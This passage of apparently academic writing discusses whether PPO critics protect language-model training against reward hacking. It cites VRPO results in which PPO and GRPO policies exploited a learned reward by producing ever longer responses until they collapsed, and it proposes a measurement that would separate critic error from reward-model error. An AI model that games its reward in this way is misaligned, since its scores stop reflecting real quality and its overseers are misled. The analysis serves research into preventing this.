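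Shan and colleagues argue that critics resist reward hacking because a baseline doesn't change the expected objective. This protects training from the critic's own errors when $\lambda=1$, but not from errors in the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* removes this protection by freezing a trained critic and using it as the reward, which makes the critic's errors part of the objective. The critic's high accuracy, reported earlier, was measured on responses from policies that had trained on the automatic checker's reward, so it doesn't show how the critic performs once a policy optimises the critic's score.

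Direct measurements under a learned reward model are rare. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, trained dialogue models with a reward model fitted to annotated conversations. PPO and GRPO both produced ever longer responses and collapsed, with final average scores of 40.1 and 36.2 per cent. Since GRPO has no critic, the critic can't have been the only cause. Their own version of PPO kept responses at a stable length and finished at 83.8 per cent. Its critic has a bottleneck that limits how much information about the text reaches the prediction, and is trained with extra losses that keep its internal representation close to that of a language model.

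Zhu, Dou and colleagues interpret this as the critic filtering out noise in the reward. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, so it can't do that on average, but with a smaller $\lambda$ its predictions partly replace the final score. A critic that can't represent a bonus for length would then give early tokens less credit for it. The same limit could also remove real but subtle differences in quality, because the training signal doesn't mark which patterns are errors.

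The study evaluates its critic against targets computed from the same noisy rewards, so a good result means that the critic agrees with the reward model, not that it predicts true quality. To separate the two, a researcher could sample continuations of each partial response and score them with both the learned reward model and a gold model of the kind Gao and colleagues used. The difference between the critic's prediction and the average learned score would be the critic's own error, and the difference between the average learned and gold scores would be the error that comes from the reward model. No published study appears to have made this measurement.
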